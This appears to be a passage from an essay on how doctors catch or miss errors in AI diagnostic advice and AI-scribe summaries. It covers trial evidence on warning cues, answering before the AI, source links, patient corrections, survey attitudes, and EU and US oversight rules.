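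Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the group's earlier trial, planted errors had lowered scores by 14.0 points, so the cues may offset about half of that loss. This comparison is rough because the trials used different models and physicians. The new trial also tested both cues together, so it can't show whether the reminder, the light or the combination made the difference.

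A hospital would want to know the effect on wrong advice and on right advice separately, but the 7.6 points appear to be an average over all six vignettes. With three vignettes of each kind, the two effects must add up to 15.2 points. If the cues made no difference when the advice was sound, they raised scores by 15.2 points when it was wrong. But a warning can also put doctors off good advice. If it cost them 3 points on the sound recommendations, the gain on the wrong ones was 18.2. In a clinic where the model is right 95% of the time, the average effect would then be

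0.05 × 18.2 − 0.95 × 3 = −1.9 points,

compared with 0.05 × 15.2 = +0.8 points if the cues did no harm to sound advice. The same trial result is therefore compatible with cues that help slightly in practice and cues that hurt.

False alarms are one way the cues could hurt. Suppose a light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones:

| Per 1,000 recommendations | Half are wrong, as in the trial | 5% are wrong |
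|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations with a red light | 400 | 40 |
| Right recommendations with a red light | 50 | 95 |
| Share of red lights that are justified | 89% | 30% |

The light is equally good at detecting errors in both columns. But where errors are rare, seven in ten red lights are false alarms, and doctors who keep finding nothing wrong may stop looking. False alarms may have had this effect on the emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen.

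It is also unclear how well the signals would work on errors that arise naturally. The researchers had altered the recommendations, introducing mistakes that the three models might never have made themselves. A difficult case that leads ChatGPT to a wrong answer may lead the other two models to the same answer, and all three could give it with high confidence. A green light would then make the error more persuasive. A trial could test this by collecting errors a model has already made instead of writing new ones.

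To rate a summary, the models would also need its source. A model given only the summary can't detect that a "severe" valve problem is really moderate. If it also has the chart or transcript, it can compare the summary with that source and could also check for omissions. This would use the hospital's computing power but take none of the doctor's time, except when a warning is false. It would not detect chest pain that the patient never mentioned.

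Explanations are another signal, though they failed to protect clinicians from biased predictions in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues. Those explanations were images, but LLMs can produce explanations in words. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models* compared formats for these. According to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a news report on the study, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy most. Radiologists were more likely to follow wrong advice when the model gave a differential diagnosis (a list of possible conditions). A list may give the impression that the alternatives have already been considered, while step-by-step reasoning gives the reader specific claims to compare with the scan.

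### Whose opinion comes first

A doctor who writes down her own diagnosis before she sees the machine's will notice if the two differ. Committing to an answer first might also strengthen her trust in her own judgment. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 1992 study by Lee and Moray which found that people go along with automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested the order in which physicians and an AI gave their opinions. The 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, each had an hour to work on up to six written cases using a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. Forty-three answered each case and then pasted their answers into the system, which gave its own analysis. The other 27 saw the AI's analysis first. In both groups, the system could also list where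 the physician and the AI agreed and disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis.

Physicians who first worked without the AI scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing its analysis. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. The 3.0 percentage point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which would most affect a patient, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9% higher, a statistically significant difference.

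This result is limited evidence against committing first because the trial had no planted errors. The AI alone averaged 87%, well above the physicians' unaided 75%, so following it more closely would tend to raise their scores. Seeing the AI first may have helped by making physicians defer to it more. If the AI were often wrong, the same deference would lower scores. To find out whether committing first protects against wrong advice, researchers would have to test both orders with planted errors.

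Answering before seeing the AI's advice doesn't fully protect clinicians from being misled by it. In Everett's trial, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after physicians saw the AI's analysis, but fell in 12. The dermatology physicians and the pathologists also answered first, and some of them still gave up correct answers.

The order also affected the AI's answers. Everett and colleagues compared answers in a sample of 58 cases. When the AI had received the physician's answers, its list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The AI was instructed to disregard the physician's answers, but they still influenced it. A physician may therefore take the AI's agreement as confirmation when the software has partly repeated her own view. Software could avoid this by analysing the case without seeing her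 answer and then showing her both answers.

Among physicians who followed the instructions, those who answered before seeing the AI's output took an average of 723 seconds per case, 92 seconds more than those who saw it first. That extra time would be almost half of a 3.1-minute consultation in the PreA trial. A clinic could ask clinicians to answer first only for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as surgery.

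Before opening an AI scribe's draft note, a doctor could jot down the three things that mattered most in the visit, perhaps a fall, a changed dose and the daughter's worry about the stairs. If the draft mentions only two of them, she knows what to add. This is a proposal, and it only helps with things she noticed and still remembers. It would also add back a little of the writing that the scribe was supposed to save her.

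### Links to the source

AI notes can link each statement to the part of the transcript it came from, so that doctors can check it without searching the whole thing. A doctor who is surprised to read that her patient is a vegetarian could click on the sentence and find that it was based on a half-hearted remark about trying to eat more meat. If the link leads to a passage about something else, the AI may have made the statement up.

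Opening a link takes only a few seconds, but checking 20 statements in a note at six seconds each takes two minutes. A doctor who checks only the surprising statements will miss errors that sound plausible. She may also mistake a related passage for proof, as the dermatology physicians did.

Links do not help clinicians find missing content, because every link starts from a sentence in the summary. If the summary leaves out the patient's fall, it will have no link about the fall.

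Software could run the links in the other direction, greying out every passage of the transcript that the note used and leaving the rest in black. If the doctor and patient made 150 statements and the note used 60, the doctor could skim the other 90 in three minutes, at two seconds each. Most would be greetings, repetitions and small talk, but they would include the fall that the note left out.

This proposal depends on accurate matching. If the note mentions a fall last year and the patient described another one on Tuesday, the software might grey out both and hide the omission. Three minutes is also a long time for a doctor with 20 notes to sign. A hospital might use the display on a sample of notes to learn what its scribe tends to leave out, instead of asking doctors to use it for every note.

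### Letting the patient correct the summary

A patient can notice that a summary is wrong without searching a transcript, and she may know things no transcript contains. The simplest way to use that knowledge is for the doctor to read her the summary's main points and ask for corrections. In Sorin and Klang's example, the patient could then explain that her tiredness began months before her shifts changed.

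When a doctor reads an AI summary aloud to a patient, the patient can easily agree with "Is that right?", especially if they don't want to seem difficult. Asking "What have I got wrong or left out?" instead makes it clear that the doctor expects mistakes. Reading 150 words aloud takes about a minute, so a doctor with a few minutes per patient might read only the two or three statements that could change the treatment.

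The AMIE study came close to trying this, because a supervising physician went over each chat with the patient. But every patient had this conversation, so the study can't show how many errors would have reached the clinic without it. A trial could give every patient a chatbot interview and have doctors read the report back to half of them. Researchers could then compare both groups' final notes with a careful interview by someone else.

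Alternatively, the doctor can show the patient the scribe's draft at the end of the visit, as the Pennsylvania doctor did in KFF Health News' account. Both of them will remember what they said better than if the doctor edits the note that evening. But most of the products in Huang's study wrote the note only after the visit, so the doctor would have to stop recording early and wait for the draft with the patient still in the room. The doctor might also write less frankly, for example about a worrying lump.

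Patients who read their notes at home through a portal have more time to spot a mistake and can ask a relative who was there, without lengthening the visit. But the correction may come after the doctor has prescribed the wrong drug, and it will probably add to the portal messages clinicians already struggle to handle. Patients who don't use the portal, or who read the language poorly, can't provide this check. The clinic also needs a way to correct the note itself, because a patient's message saying "I never had a stroke" is of little use if the next doctor reads only the note.

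None of these methods helps much with preferences that never came up, such as a fear of surgery that nobody asked about.

### Making room for preferences

A hospital could require every summary written before a preference-sensitive decision to include a field for the patient's preferences. An empty field would remind the surgeon to ask. The requirement would also give developers better reference notes for grading AI drafts.

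However, required fields encourage empty phrases. A busy surgeon may type "discussed, patient agrees" for everyone. If software fills in the field, it may supply a preference the patient never expressed, or miss one she did. In the JMIR study, the models left out most of the personal content even though the prompt specified what kind to include. A safer version would accept only the patient's own words, with the date, or the entry "not asked". A hospital could then count the unasked questions and see where to start, for example if 60 of 100 summaries before knee surgery said "not asked".

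A doctor can also ask an open question, such as "What would you most like to sort out today?", before she opens the AI report. She then hears the patient's account before the AI summary can anchor her, and may learn that the patient came about something else, as two people in the AMIE study did. This form of committing first suits summaries because the doctor cannot form her own view of a patient she hasn't yet heard.

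The closest evidence is the "something else" study that Sorin and Klang cite, but it tested the doctor's wording and involved no AI report. Patients who have just spent several minutes with a chatbot may resent repeating their story. The doctor could avoid this by saying that she has the report and wants to hear what matters most before reading it. Researchers could randomise whether doctors ask the question before or after opening the report, record the visits, and count the concerns and preferences that patients express.

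### What patients want from AI summaries

Zhou, Hoda and Ling (2026), in *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health*, surveyed 275 people in Australia about AI-written consultation summaries. Of these, 68.4% would rather have an AI summary than none. Respondents also expected a clinician to be involved.

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Clinicians should remain responsible for the accuracy of AI output | 90.9% |
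| I would be more comfortable if my doctor reviewed the summary first | 88.0% |
| I expect to be told how to raise concerns about AI tools | 86.9% |
| AI tools may omit or misrepresent important information | 75.6% |
| Suspecting that AI wrote a summary would lower my trust in it | 42.2% |

The participants also read part of an invented conversation between a doctor and a woman named Camila, whose grandmother had dementia and had just left hospital. They then compared a summary by GPT-4 with one by a general practitioner, without knowing which was which. About 71% preferred the AI's summary, the same share thought it captured the key issues better, and 61.8% found it more empathetic. When asked to identify the AI's summary, 53.8% chose correctly, which is close to chance.

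Respondents' comments suggest that they judged empathy largely by wording. One person noticed that the doctor's summary said the grandmother "suffers from" dementia, while the AI's summary used a plainer phrase. Patients who judge a summary by its tone may overlook factual errors, though the survey included no planted errors to test this.

Both summaries also omitted that the doctor had told Camila he wanted to make sure her grandmother had enough support from the family and from community services the hospital could arrange. The participants had the conversation in front of them, but to find omissions like this, the survey would have had to ask what was missing. It asked them to choose between the two summaries, so a majority could call one better even though both left out the offer of help.

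The sample was younger than the Australian population and highly educated, and people who answer online surveys may be more comfortable with technology. The comparison also used a single excerpt, so it is weak evidence of how patients would judge summaries of other visits.

*How do patients feel about their doctor using AI scribes?* (Zhou, Ling and Hoda, 2026), an article for clinicians, recommends a visible sign-off stamp so that patients know their clinician stands behind the summary. The stamp responds to what participants asked for, but like the disclosure that named Dr. T. as the author, it may lead patients to assume more checking than took place. A more informative stamp would describe what the doctor had done, for example "Dr. T. checked the medicines and the plan against the record", and give the patient a way to report a mistake.

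### What the rules require

In the European Commission's current text, *Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or override its output, and stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

The medical provisions do not apply yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), a regulation of 8 July, amended the Act to postpone its duties for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by safety law. Medical devices belong to the second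 group. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that the Commission had proposed moving them to a part of the Act with lighter requirements, but the final compromise kept them under both the high-risk rules and the existing law on devices.

Whether these duties cover a scribe depends on its purpose. Software that suggests a diagnosis may well count as a medical device, while software that only writes up the visit may not. Article 14 might therefore not apply to a scribe that leaves an important symptom out of a note.

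Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question how well the AI Act's provision on automation bias fits the problem. Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act mentions, and they found nothing in its drafting history to explain why. They also argue that the Act's division of responsibility between AI providers and the organisations that use AI doesn't match the causes of the bias. A provider can design a screen that makes errors easier to see, but it can't control how many patients a hospital books into a morning.

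Making users aware of automation bias is also a modest goal, since planted errors misled even the trained physicians in the first trial by Qazi's group. A company could meet this duty by adding a warning to the manual.

Technical standards are supposed to turn the article into specific requirements. In December 2025, the European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight was still in development, according to the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency. Such a standard could require companies to test whether typical users catch errors under realistic time pressure, which would be more useful than checking that an override button exists.

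Under the US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that supports clinical decisions does not count as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. In January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration revised its guidance on how it applies this condition. The condition requires only that clinicians be able to review the basis, so a product might meet it by displaying sources that few clinicians have time to read. The condition does not apply to an AI scribe that makes no recommendations.

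Professional rules mostly address the individual clinician. Ahpra, which regulates health professionals in Australia, tells practitioners who use scribes that they remain responsible for the accuracy of their records and should obtain the patient's informed consent. But patients can consent with too little information. In the survey by Lawrence and colleagues, many patients who accepted a scribe after a short explanation no longer did after a fuller one. Guidance could specify what clinicians should tell patients and let patients pause the recording without giving a reason.

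### Responsibility and the time to check

Patients, regulators and the vendors' defenders in Ontario all assign the final check to clinicians. AHRQ calls clinicians "the final filter" and warns that this arrangement depends on people reviewing AI output effectively and consistently, which they don't always do. It also notes that organisations introduce AI to lighten clinicians' mental workload, but clinicians may have to review less carefully to get that benefit.

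A 15-minute visit produces roughly 2,100 words of conversation. Reading the transcript at 240 words a minute takes almost nine minutes, so a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would need nearly three hours to check every note against what people said. If a rule makes her responsible for every omission but she has no extra time, she will probably rely on memory, read the parts that look important and sign the note.

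Holding doctors responsible for mistakes can still have some effect, since they may check doses more carefully or stop using a tool that makes too many errors. But they can't choose how many patients they see, which scribe the hospital buys, or whether the software links its statements to the transcript. Ontario gave accuracy little weight when it chose scribes, which left more of the checking to doctors who had no part in that decision.

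Hospitals could pay someone to check a random sample of notes in full. Checking two of each doctor's 20 daily notes against their transcripts would take about 18 minutes. This would leave any errors in the other 18 notes uncorrected, but over several weeks it would show how often the scribe omits something important and how often doctors catch it. The hospital could then decide whether to change the software, book fewer patients or give doctors time to read.
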